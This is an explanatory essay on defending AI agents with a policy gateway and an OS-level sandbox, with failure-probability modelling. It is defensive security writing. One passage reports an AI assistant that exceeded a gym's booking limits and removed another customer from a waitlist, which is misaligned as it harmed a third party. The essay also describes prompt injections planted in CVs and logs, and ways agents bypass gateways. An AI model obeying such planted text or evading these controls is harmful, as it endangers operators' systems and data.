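# Gateway and sandbox: layered controls against a compromised AI agent

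## The agent, the gateway and the sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses again. Agents write and test software, read server logs, respond to alerts and change live systems, so a wrong action can delete data or send it to a stranger. Many operators therefore place a gateway between the agent and whatever it acts on, to permit or refuse each requested action under a written policy. Another control, the sandbox, limits which files running code can open, which processes it can start and which addresses it can reach. The operating system, a virtual machine or the network enforces these limits.

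A common rule among security engineers is to plan for the gateway to fail. They assume that it will permit a harmful action, or that the action will bypass it, and they build the sandbox to limit the damage on its own. Whether the rule is sound depends on where each control sits and what information it receives.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) uses about as simple an agent as one can build. Its five tools let it list files, read a file, write a file, run a shell command and send a web request. At each step the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a file path and the text to write there. The surrounding program runs the function and appends the output to the text the model reads at the next step.

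In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) proposes a design for agents that manage clusters of servers and explains why this loop is hard to secure. Tool output goes back into the model's input, so data from any tool can influence every later choice. The agent chooses its tools and arguments at run time, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they would a program's. If the agent also keeps notes between sessions, a bad input can persist into later ones.

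Prompt injection exploits all this with text that arrives as data but takes effect as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text somewhere the AI system will later read it, without ever accessing the system directly. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The model may well do so.

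Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for a language model, because the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight. He expects both to make attacks harder but doubts that anything will stop them completely. He argues from how the models work and gives no attack success rates.

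An agent with tools can do more harm than giving a bad answer. In one of Narasimha's examples, an attacker controls a single program on a shared cluster and uses it to log an instruction for any reader to free up capacity by shutting down the checkout service. An agent investigating an unrelated fault reads the log. If the model follows the instruction and the agent has broad permissions, the shop stops taking orders. The attacker doesn't need a password for the checkout service because being able to write to a log is enough.

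### One tool call from proposal to effect

Another case from Narasimha shows the ordinary path of an action. After an alert about a high error rate in the checkout service, the agent reads the recent logs and proposes a restart. It sends a short structured message with the name of the restart function, the name of the service and the part of the cluster where the service runs. The agent has no network route to the cluster's control interface, so the message can go only to the gateway.

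The gateway identifies the agent making the request and the user it is acting for. It then passes the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and some details of the session to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules and returns a decision. The rules need to cover arguments as well as tool names, because a function that sets how many copies of a service run is routine when the number is five but causes an outage when it is zero. The rules in this design require a person to approve a restart in production, so the gateway holds the call and shows an on-call engineer the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that call and expires, so no one can reuse it for a different action.

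Once the engineer approves, the gateway forwards the call to a tool server, which holds credentials that the agent lacks. The tool server sends the request to the cluster's API server, which applies its own rules before changing what runs on the cluster. The service restarts, the agent receives a report of the result, and the loop continues.

Those last rules are resource-side checks, limits that the target system itself enforces. One of them rejects any attempt by an agent's account to scale a service down to zero, which the gateway also forbids. Narasimha duplicates the rule on purpose, because the gateway has more context and can refuse earlier, while the API server's copy still applies if the agent gets hold of a token and contacts the API server directly.

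A coding agent has to run its code to see whether it works, and a request to run a script is a single tool call. The gateway can examine the command before the script starts, but the script may then open files, launch other programs and make network connections without sending further tool calls through the gateway. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system, since an application-level filter cannot monitor a subprocess and attackers commonly use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

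Some systems mix the two routes. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the sandbox has no network connection, yet one of the agent's legitimate tasks is to upload a status report. A mediator, a component outside the sandbox that carries out approved actions on the agent's behalf, sends the report instead. The request never enters the sandbox's network path, so the sandbox offers no protection against anything the mediator does. The same is true of the restart above, because the tool server also runs outside the agent's sandbox. The sandbox still limits the damage if the gateway wrongly approves a script, but a wrongly approved mediated action is limited only by the mediator's own credentials and whatever the target system checks.

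### What a sandbox enforces

Programs open files, start processes and use the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox works at that level or below it, so it covers every process inside, however the process started.

Sandboxes usually protect files by giving the code a private working directory and making everything else read-only or absent. NVIDIA's security team considers it mandatory to block writes outside that directory. Some files elsewhere, such as the settings a command shell loads when it starts, later run automatically outside the sandbox, so a program that can alter them can escape. The team also wants the agent's own configuration files locked, even inside the working directory, because they can hold startup commands and the lists of permitted and forbidden actions. An agent could change its gateway's policy by editing those lists.

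Narasimha's sample sandbox runs code without administrator rights, gives it no way to acquire them, and caps it at one processor core, one gibibyte of memory and 512 mebibytes of temporary storage. It also contains no access token for the cluster. The design blocks all network traffic by default. An allowlist then lets the agent contact only the gateway, the model's address and the service that looks up internet names. The sandboxes for generated code normally get no egress (outbound network traffic).

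Sandboxes differ in how much of the host's kernel the code inside can touch, and engineers rank their strength roughly by that.

In a process sandbox, the lightest kind, the operating system attaches rules to a program and to everything it starts. Apple's Seatbelt, on macOS, works this way. A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and network, which makes it convenient to set up and discard, but the code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. Narasimha notes that a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough to let the code escape.

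A user-space kernel such as gVisor sits between the code and the host's kernel. It is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself, so the code reaches far less of the host's kernel, but programs that make many system calls run somewhat slower. A virtual machine gives the code a complete guest kernel of its own. Kata Containers runs each workload in a small virtual machine, while a full virtual machine runs a whole system. Either way, an attacker with a working exploit for the host's kernel must first defeat the kernel in front of it. Narasimha presents gVisor and Kata as alternatives and reports no measurements of either, so the ranking is based on their architecture, not on counts of escapes.

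How strongly a sandbox isolates the agent is also separate from what its policy allows. A virtual machine with open internet access won't stop a compromised agent from sending out a password stored inside it. Even a plain process sandbox would prevent this if it had no network route, unless the attacker could exploit a kernel flaw.

### What each layer can see

The gateway and the sandbox act at different moments and on different information. Singh and Srinivasa set out the difference for four common actions:

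| Action | Information at the gateway | Information at the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path as the agent wrote it | The path after the system has resolved it |
| Write a file | The path as the agent wrote it | The permissions of the storage behind that path |
| Send a web request | The service name and the content of the request | The network address |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and network connections that the command tries to use |

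A written path can differ from the resolved one because a file name can be an alias for another file. A gateway rule checks the name in the request, but the operating system follows any aliases to the actual file and applies that file's permissions. Shell commands are even harder to check this way, because a command's text may reveal very little about what the program will do.

For web requests, the gateway has an advantage over the sandbox because it has access to the content being sent. A network rule in the sandbox checks only the address, so it can't distinguish a clean status report from one with a secret pasted into it. Singh and Srinivasa caution, however, that the table shows what information is available, not whether a given policy uses it.

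The two columns overlap little, which is a good reason to run both controls, but it also means that some actions pass only one real check. If a task requires uploads to a particular service, every layer has to allow that address, and only a component that reads the content can distinguish a legitimate upload from a theft. Damage done through a destination or function that the task needs is called permitted-channel harm.

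### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and which components the defender relies on. Narasimha states the central assumption directly: "we grant the attacker the agent." Narasimha assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every later tool and every argument. The agent is then compromised, meaning that the defender must assume its next actions are hostile.

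The model is therefore not a security boundary. Training, careful system prompts and input filters make misbehaviour rarer, and Narasimha keeps them as good practice. They do not count towards the guarantee, because an attacker can search for the cases in which they fail. David C similarly asks designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and he measures the stakes by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Engineers call this the blast radius, meaning everything a compromised agent could damage or disclose from where it runs.

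The assumption is too pessimistic for many real attacks. The attacker in Singh and Srinivasa's experiments can only plant text in material that the agent will read, such as a project's instructions or a tool's output. That attacker cannot alter the model or the controls and does not adapt to them, and a planted instruction may have no effect. A design that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands this one, but it requires tight limits that will sometimes interfere with legitimate work.

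The pessimistic assumption also covers accidents. Narasimha describes a case with no attacker, in which an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the real problem is a failing database. A cap on restarts works the same way whether the cause is malice or a mistake, because it depends only on what the agent does.

An injection typically does serious harm only when a single session combines exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and some way to communicate outward or change state. Narasimha takes this observation from the programmer Simon Willison, and Meta later turned it into a design rule. Removing any one of these conditions sharply reduces what an injection can achieve. A sandbox can remove outward communication by blocking the network, or sensitive access by containing no credentials, without judging the agent's intentions.

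Narasimha lists the kernel, the container runtime, the identity system, the policy engines and the gateway among the components the defender relies on. A defender who plans for the gateway's failure can't count on the gateway or its policy engine. The defense then depends on the isolation mechanism, the network rules and the resource-side checks, and a flaw in the isolation mechanism remains a risk.

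### The older principles behind the design

Most of these ideas come from the study of shared mainframe computers, where many users ran programs on one machine and the operators could not trust all of them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, which *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces for a university course. Two of the eight matter most here.

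*Least privilege* requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which is also a reason to use a sandbox. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder added that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. NVIDIA's team likewise rejects approvals that a user grants once and an agent then reuses.

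A third principle from the same page, fail-safe defaults, explains the preference for allowlists. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a denylist tends to let something through that normal use may never reveal.

Saltzer and Schroeder also define a harder goal, *confinement*, in which the system lets a borrowed program use certain data but prevents the program from releasing it. An agent that must read a secret setting and also upload reports poses this problem, which a network allowlist only partly solves.

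Three years earlier Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described for the US Air Force what a trustworthy checking mechanism would look like. The *reference monitor* validates every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
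- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer then in use. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while working on the user's behalf. The operating system could not count as the monitor itself because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

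Anderson's requirements correspond closely to the three ways an agent's gateway can fail: takeover, bypass and logic error. The second requirement, preventing bypass, is the hardest for a coding agent's gateway to meet, because a script accesses files and the network without any further tool call. A sandbox comes closer to meeting it for code that runs inside, since that code cannot open a file or a connection without going through the kernel or whatever stands in for it. The sandbox does less well on size. A modern kernel is far larger than anything Anderson would have accepted, which is part of the argument for putting a smaller layer in front of it.

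A *confused deputy* failure occurs when a program mistakenly uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

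Every check in that story worked as its rule required. Hardy blamed the failure on the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both names a file and grants permission to use it, so that users could pass on only the access they already had.

In an agent system, the same confusion can arise at the mediator, which holds strong credentials and acts on requests from an agent that may be working for an attacker. Narasimha proposes that the mediator act with the combined identity of the user and the agent, so that a request succeeds only if both have the right to make it. David C is more pessimistic about the agent, which is also a deputy. Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably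 distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's text.

*Defence in depth* means placing several barriers between an attacker and whatever is being protected. In a 2000 brochure on protecting military networks, the US Joint Staff compared it to a medieval castle with ditches, walls and towers. The Joint Staff also warned that a defence that repeats the same method at every barrier may fail against a variety of attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should make up for the weaknesses of another.

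Nuclear engineers set a stricter condition. The 2006 safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describe defence in depth as consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone was harmed, and require each level to be independently effective. A gateway and a sandbox satisfy the Joint Staff's advice fairly well, because they use different methods and different information. The IAEA's requirement is harder to meet, because the sandbox must still work in the circumstances that made the gateway fail.

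## What insurance against bypass and logic errors means

The case for building a sandbox that works without the gateway has four premises:

1. The gateway can fail. It may permit a harmful action, or the action may never pass through it.
2. Whatever makes the gateway fail leaves the sandbox working.
3. The sandbox refuses the harmful action by itself, without using anything the gateway decided.
4. The protection is worth its cost in money, speed and work that the agent can no longer do.

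An operator who accepts all four should design the sandbox as if the gateway did not exist. But the sandbox will not help if one fault disables both controls, or if the sandbox permits the harmful action even when it is working correctly.

A gateway can fail, although some results appear to suggest otherwise. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested fifteen models on eight attack scenarios. Six of the models attempted the dangerous action at least once in half or more of their scenarios, yet no attempt got past the gateway. Kodathala attributes this to the policy, which banned the kind of tool each attack needed. The experiment also submitted every attempt to that policy. This design could not have revealed a bypass and was unlikely to reveal a mistake in the rules.

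### Bypass, logic error and takeover

In a bypass, a harmful action reaches its target without passing through the gateway. Kodathala found one in a separate test with two agent runtimes, the programs that run the agent's loop. Both had built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web. When Kodathala connected the gateway but left those tools on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the gateway, so the bypass required no attack on it.

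A sandbox protects against this kind of bypass if the built-in tools run inside it. According to NVIDIA's security team, many products sandbox only the tools that run shell commands. File editing, search and the scripts that start automatically on certain events often run outside the sandbox, where only the application's own checks apply. An action performed through one of these can avoid both the gateway and the sandbox.

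In a logic error, the gateway receives a harmful action and permits it because its rule, parsing or data is wrong. A typical example is a script whose command line looks harmless. The sandbox protects against the error if the script runs inside it and tries something the sandbox forbids. It doesn't help if a mediator carries out the approved action outside the sandbox.

A takeover is worse, because the agent gains control of the gateway or its credentials. A sandbox can make a takeover less likely by keeping the gateway's files and keys out of the agent's reach. After a takeover, the attacker can act from outside the sandbox with the gateway's authority, so limits on the agent's files and processes no longer help much. Kodathala accepts that a fully compromised gateway machine defeats the whole design.

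### Event, extent, exclusions and premium

Comparing the sandbox to an insurance policy helps specify four terms. The covered event is a harmful action by code inside the sandbox that the gateway either permitted or never received, whether the cause was an attack or an honest mistake.

The sandbox protects only against the actions it forbids, but this protection doesn't depend on the gateway. Narasimha works through a hypothetical example in which injected text leads the agent to write a malicious script. The script looks for a cluster access token, but the sandbox contains none, and a monitoring program kills any process that opens the place where such tokens are normally stored. When the script then attacks the host's kernel, it first has to defeat the extra kernel in front of it. It also has no network route, so it can't download more tools or send out anything it finds.

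A sandbox can protect less the longer it runs. Over several weeks it collects credentials, downloaded code and files from earlier projects, so a compromised agent has more to steal. NVIDIA's team recommends using a fresh sandbox for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as once a week for a virtual machine.

The exclusions need as much attention as the cover:

- A takeover gives the attacker authority outside the sandbox.
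- A mediator can carry out a harmful action that never enters the sandbox.
- A flaw in the isolation software can let code escape.
- Permitted-channel harm uses a route that the task needs. Narasimha gives the address of the model itself as an example, since the agent must send its working text there, and any secrets in that text go to the model's provider.
- A person may act on what the agent produces. If an engineer accepts a subtly harmful code change, the sandbox has no say in it.

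The premium is what the operator gives up for the protection. NVIDIA's team says that running a virtual machine often adds little delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model, though it gives no figures. Losing the use of some tools can be a bigger drawback than the delay. In Narasimha's design, blocking the network by default breaks any tool that fetches documentation from the web.

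The price also depends on what the operator can buy ready-made. Narasimha compares the three large cloud companies' cluster services as of late 2026. Google supplies a managed sandbox for agents that starts in under a second. Amazon supplies none, so its customers must install the isolation software and keep it patched. Microsoft charges extra for network rules that filter by site name, and warns that these rules may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second for each unit of the workload.

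Tightening the gateway instead has a drawback too, because a rule strict enough to stop unfamiliar actions will stop some useful ones. In Kodathala's test on a set of simulated banking tasks, a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 80%. That figure is rough, because the whole drop came from one blocked payment to a new recipient.

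In the documentation for its coding agent, Anthropic recommends layering containers, network restrictions, file controls and a checking proxy for high-security environments, and says that the right combination depends on the threat model. That seems reasonable, because a compromised agent can do far more harm if it can read customer records than if it works on public code in a disposable machine.

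### What remains when the gateway fails

A little set notation makes it clearer what the sandbox has to achieve. Let H be the set of all harmful actions, G the actions the gateway permits and S the actions the sandbox permits. The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". While both controls work, an action inside the sandbox can do harm only if it is harmful and both controls permit it:

H ∩ G ∩ S

After a bypass, the gateway's decision no longer matters. The harmful actions that remain possible are

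H ∩ S

A logic error enlarges G, because the gateway now permits actions it should refuse. The operator doesn't know which actions these are, or they would fix the rule, so the safe assumption is that G might include anything. The result is again H ∩ S, so the operator has to be able to tolerate everything in H ∩ S.

An operator can easily underestimate H ∩ S, the set of harmful actions that the sandbox permits. If the gateway refuses nearly everything harmful, H ∩ G ∩ S will be almost empty even when the sandbox permits far too much. A test of the two controls together may then find no harm and give the operator no information about H ∩ S.

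Suppose a coding agent works in a sandbox with a private working directory and no network route. It sends requests through mediators, including one that uploads status reports and one that manages a live service. The table lists five harmful actions and what happens if the gateway wrongly permits each one.

| Harmful action | Carried out by | Outcome after the gateway's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Send a password to an outside address | A script in the sandbox | Blocked, because there is no network route |
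| Change the settings that a command shell loads at startup | A script in the sandbox | Blocked, because the file is outside the working directory |
| Delete the project's source files | A script in the sandbox | Succeeds, because the agent needs to write there |
| Put a password in a status report | A mediator | Succeeds, unless the reporting service rejects the report |
| Shut down the live service | A mediator | Succeeds, unless the system that runs the service refuses |

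The deletion belongs to H ∩ S. Most operators would tolerate it if they kept a copy of the source files somewhere the agent can't write, so whether an action is tolerable often depends on whether somebody can undo it.

For the two mediated actions, S drops out, so the remaining harmful actions are H ∩ G however strict the sandbox is. Singh and Srinivasa measured this effect in experiments where mediation restored legitimate uploads but also let secrets through.

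The second layer for a mediated action therefore has to be a resource-side check. Let R be the set of actions that the target system accepts from the mediator. Harm is then possible only in H ∩ G ∩ R, or in H ∩ R if the gateway fails. A rule in the live service's own system can block the shutdown. The password in the status report is harder to stop, because the reporting service would have to detect a password in ordinary text. Narasimha's remedy acts earlier by keeping credentials in the tool servers, which never return them to the agent, so it has no password to put in the report.

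The notation treats actions one at a time, but Kodathala points out that a series of individually permitted calls can produce a result nobody wanted. It also assumes that S stays the same when the gateway fails. A correlated failure, in which one fault affects both controls, would enlarge both G and S.

### A resource-side check in Kubernetes

Narasimha illustrates such a check with sample rules for Kubernetes, a widely used program that runs containers across a cluster of servers. Its ordinary permissions set which operations an account may perform on which kinds of object. They can let an account change the number of copies of a service, but they can't allow every number except zero.

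The API server can use an admission policy to reject a request based on its content. Narasimha's sample includes a policy that duplicates the ban on scaling to zero. The sample also prevents agents from deleting any workload, or from altering workloads in the parts of the cluster reserved for Kubernetes itself and for the agents. If the API server can't evaluate the policy, it refuses the request.

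The sample policy, as printed, applies only to accounts in a namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster) called "agents". It therefore applies to an agent that skips the gateway and contacts the API server with its own account. In normal operation, however, the request comes from a tool server, whose account is in a different namespace, so the policy does not apply. The sample on its own thus covers that bypass but not a logic error at the gateway. Narasimha's full architecture also covers the logic error by applying the policies to the tool servers' accounts.

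Narasimha judges that every threat in the design faces at least two layers of control. This judgment is based on analysis, as Narasimha has not measured how often attacks succeed. Such an analysis can easily overlook details like the account condition.

### Why the gateway cannot insure the sandbox

The protection runs mostly in one direction. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on agent safety, describes a typical design for cloud agents. Each agent session runs in an isolated environment and reaches the outside world only through the gateway, which he calls "the singular hole in the box". The gateway applies exact rules to each tool call. His sample rule lets a refund agent issue refunds only below 500, whatever instructions the model has received.

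Agents can't avoid the gateway in this design because the sandbox stops them from sending network traffic anywhere else. The gateway therefore depends on the sandbox. If the network block fails, the agent can contact the refund service directly and the gateway's limit no longer applies, so one failure removes both controls. But if the gateway wrongly approves a script, the sandbox's network block and file restrictions still apply.

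NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making Unauthorized Outbound Connections?*, a page about its own product, describes the same arrangement as "two independent layers". One layer is a gateway that checks every outbound connection, and the other is a container whose only network path leads to that gateway. The container may keep working when the gateway's policy is wrong, but the gateway can check every connection only while the container forces them all through it.

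A gateway can still help somewhat when the sandbox fails. NVIDIA's security team thinks that operating-system limits should make filters on individual commands redundant, but adds that such filters may be useful if the sandbox is misconfigured. For example, if the sandbox leaves a sensitive directory writable, a gateway rule can still block a direct request to write there. This works against accidents and clumsy injections, but not reliably against an attacker who puts the same operation inside a script.

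Kodathala ranks three remedies for bypass by strength. The weakest is a program that inspects the agent's configuration and reports an error if overlapping built-in tools are still on. A stronger remedy is a network whose only exit is the gateway, as in Brooker's design. The strongest keeps all secrets on the gateway. The agent refers to a credential by name, and the gateway inserts the real one after approving the call, so an agent that escapes onto the open network has no password to use. The design then depends less on the network block, but a takeover of the gateway is more damaging because every secret is stored there.

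If an agent reaches a service directly, the outcome depends on the service. Brooker expects cloud services to cope fairly well, since their designers usually assume that clients may be hostile and restrict them strictly. Some services are less strict. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, commented on news reports about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The booking system accepted both changes. A sandbox would have had to let the assistant reach that system, so only a check at the booking system, or a rule that examined the content of each request, could have stopped them.

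### A published gateway, as printed

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* includes enough code to apply these distinctions to a real design. The article describes the system as a reference implementation, not a hardened one, so its errors are understandable, and they are also common ones.

In this system, an agent sends the gateway a request to apply a plan, which is a file describing servers and other resources to create, change or delete. The policy has four conditions: the agent's role must cover the environment the plan would change, the plan's hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents) must match a registered one, the plan must not be destructive, and the request must arrive during working hours. Approved requests join a queue, and a separate program, the runner, carries them out. The runner is a mediator, so a sandbox around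 the agent would not limit what the runner does.

The article gives the permitted hours as Monday to Friday, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code checks the hour in New York time. In summer the gateway therefore accepts changes from 13:00 to 21:00 UTC, so it wrongly refuses requests from 09:00 to 13:00 UTC and wrongly accepts them from 17:00 to 21:00 UTC. The code takes the day of the week from the machine's local time zone. On a machine set to Sydney time, the gateway would also accept changes on Sunday afternoon in New York, because it is already Monday in Sydney.

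A sandbox would not prevent this logic error because its file and network limits don't depend on the time of day. The change itself may be normal, and the harm comes from making it when nobody is at work to notice a problem. The target system could refuse changes outside the permitted period, or the operator could issue the runner a credential that works only during it.

The ban on destructive plans has a different flaw. The code checks only whether the file's name ends in "-destroy.plan", so a plan with an ordinary name can still delete a database, perhaps because its author wanted to replace the database. The list of registered hashes reduces this risk, since somebody must have registered the plan first, but that person may also have missed the deletion. A sandbox would again not help much, because the runner needs access to the systems it manages. Giving the runner an account without permission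 to delete databases would prevent the loss.

The runner is meant to provide containment. For each job, it creates a new namespace, applies the plan and then deletes the namespace, even if the job fails. But the printed command that applies the changes specifies neither the new namespace nor the plan that the gateway approved. It applies whatever is in a fixed directory called "infra", so the runner may carry out a different plan from the approved one. That would be closer to a bypass than to a logic error, because the gateway would never have examined the changes the runner made.

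The new namespace doesn't confine those changes either. The files in the directory determine where they are applied, and deleting an empty namespace afterwards doesn't undo them. The author acknowledges part of the problem, noting that the hash isn't cryptographically tied to what the runner executes and that the namespaces lack their own narrowly scoped accounts and network rules.

The article suggests that larger organisations move the runner into small virtual machines or dedicated clusters. A virtual machine would protect the host from hostile code in a plan, but the runner would still need to connect to the systems it manages, so it could still apply the wrong plan to them. The runner should instead apply exactly the file that the gateway approved, using a credential that works only in the intended environment.

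The stated aim is that no single component should have enough authority to cause damage alone, but the printed code does not enforce this limit on the runner.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to publish advice on these designs. The most prominent example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency's cyber security centre wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

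The agencies tell operators to use several overlapping layers of security rather than rely on a single mechanism. They want containment that limits the damage from unexpected behaviour, separate domains for high-risk agents, and isolated environments from which agents can't write to the logs. They also recommend a central policy decision point that checks identity and authority for every request. A central gateway makes it easier to keep rules consistent, but a mistake in it may affect every agent in the organisation, so the other layers matter more.

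Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They would also restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which many businesses already using agents would find hard to accept. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a companion sheet on a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns that authentication, authorisation and input validation are still necessary but do not adequately address the new risks.

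Requiring layers to overlap is weaker than requiring each one to work on its own. The agencies ask for regular assessments of whether an agent can get past its guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approvals, but they do not explicitly ask anyone to switch off one layer and check whether the next one holds.

### The gateway-off test

Narasimha proposes testing each control by disabling the layers above it and confirming that the control alone prevents the harmful outcome, but leaves the experiment to future work. Any operator can begin applying this test to the gateway on paper.

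The operator lists every file, process, network address and credential available to code in the sandbox, and every function a mediator will perform on request. They then cross out whatever the sandbox or the target system refuses without the gateway's help. A compromised agent can still reach the remaining entries. For each one, the operator decides whether they could tolerate its worst use.

Without the policy, the InfoQ system's runner will apply anything in its directory to any system its account can change. The printed code doesn't limit what that account can change.

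Narasimha's own design does better, but it still has gaps if the gateway approves everything. Code changes still need a person's review, because that happens in the code repository. If the admission policy covers the tool servers' accounts, the API server still refuses to delete a workload or scale one to zero. But the gateway also holds calls for human approval and limits repeated actions. Without those controls, the agent could restart a production service repeatedly or reduce it from many copies to one. An operator who can't accept that risk needs another limit at the cluster.

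The next step should be a trial on a copy of the system with fake secrets. The tester should imitate a logic error by leaving the gateway connected and setting it to approve every request. To imitate a bypass, the tester should run code inside the sandbox that tries to reach files and addresses directly, and should switch on any built-in tools that the agent might use instead of the gateway. The tester should not simply disconnect the gateway, because in designs like Brooker's that would leave the agent with no way out, and the trial would understate the damage.

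The tester also has to find out which control refused each action. In Singh and Srinivasa's main experiments, the surrounding program rejected some calls before they reached the sandbox, so some refusals attributed to the sandbox actually came from that program. Such preliminary checks perform the gateway's function and should be off during the trial. Singh and Srinivasa judged the outcome by checking for changed files and delivered messages, which is safer than trusting the controls' logs.

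Passing the test shows that the sandbox can stop those actions when somebody deliberately removes the gateway's protection. But a real failure might come from a faulty configuration file that both controls load, which could take down the sandbox too.

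## The probability that both layers fail

The separate failure rates of the gateway and the sandbox aren't enough to work out how often both fail together, and an estimate based on them can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

A control fails, for this purpose, when it permits a harmful action. The chance that both controls fail on the same action is

P(both fail) = P(gateway fails) × P(sandbox fails, given that the gateway failed)

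Suppose the gateway permits 1% of harmful actions and the sandbox, tested by itself, also permits 1%. (These rates are invented for illustration, as are all others below without a named source.) The probability that both fail is the gateway's failure rate multiplied by the sandbox's failure rate on the harmful actions the gateway has already permitted. That second rate equals the 1% measured over all harmful actions only if the controls fail independently, meaning that a gateway failure doesn't change the chance that the sandbox fails. In that case, 0.01% of harmful actions, or one in 10,000, get through both.

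Out of 10,000 harmful actions, this gateway permits 100. If the sandbox permits one of those 100, the joint failure rate is 0.01%, the result of multiplying the two failure rates. If it permits ten, the joint rate is 0.1%. If it permits all 100, the joint rate is 1%, and the sandbox has blocked nothing that the gateway missed. In all three cases, the sandbox could permit 100 of the 10,000 actions overall, a failure rate of 1%. The cases differ only in how many of those actions the gateway also permits.

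This limits what an operator can learn from testing the sandbox with the gateway set to approve everything. If the tester tries a broad range of harmful actions, the test measures the sandbox's overall failure rate. To estimate how often the sandbox fails when the gateway has also failed, the tester has to count only the harmful actions that the working gateway would have permitted, and a good gateway permits very few.

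We can talk about the probability that a gateway fails even if its fixed rules give the same answer to the same request every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain why, for software in general, in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it again until somebody fixes the fault. But nobody knows exactly which inputs will arrive, or which of them the program will handle wrongly, so its failures are still uncertain to the people who run it.

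### One cause that disables both layers

The simplest way for both layers to fail together is a common-cause failure. Rausand's risk assessment lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, define this as the failure of two or more items within a specified time, from a shared cause, which may stop the system from doing its job. For a gateway and a sandbox, the cause could be a shared configuration file, a stolen administrator's password or a fault in the machine that runs them both.

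Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries often use the beta-factor model to allow for such causes. Let p be the probability that a layer fails, and assume it is the same for both layers. Let β be the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause. Both layers then fail if the shared cause occurs, which has probability βp, or if each happens to fail for a reason of its own. Each layer's own failures have probability (1−β)p, and the model treats them as independent, so

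P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. They add up to a joint failure rate of about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, even though that cause accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures.

Assuming independence underestimates the joint failure rate by a larger factor as the layers improve. If the operator improves both layers until each fails only 0.1% of the time, and β stays at 10%, the joint rate is about 0.01%. That is a hundred times the 0.0001% predicted under independence. At that point, removing a shared dependency is probably more useful than improving either layer further.

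*The Beta Factor Method*, a help page from the reliability software vendor ReliaSoft, applies the model to a pair of redundant disks. The calculated probability of losing both within a year is 0.0016. Leaving out the shared cause lowers it to 0.0003, about a fifth as much.

β is hard to estimate because joint failures are too rare to count. Engineers often estimate it by scoring a system's design and operation against a checklist written by experts. They have even less data for software, but an operator can still list what the gateway and the sandbox share and ask what happens if each item fails.

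### Cases that are hard for both layers

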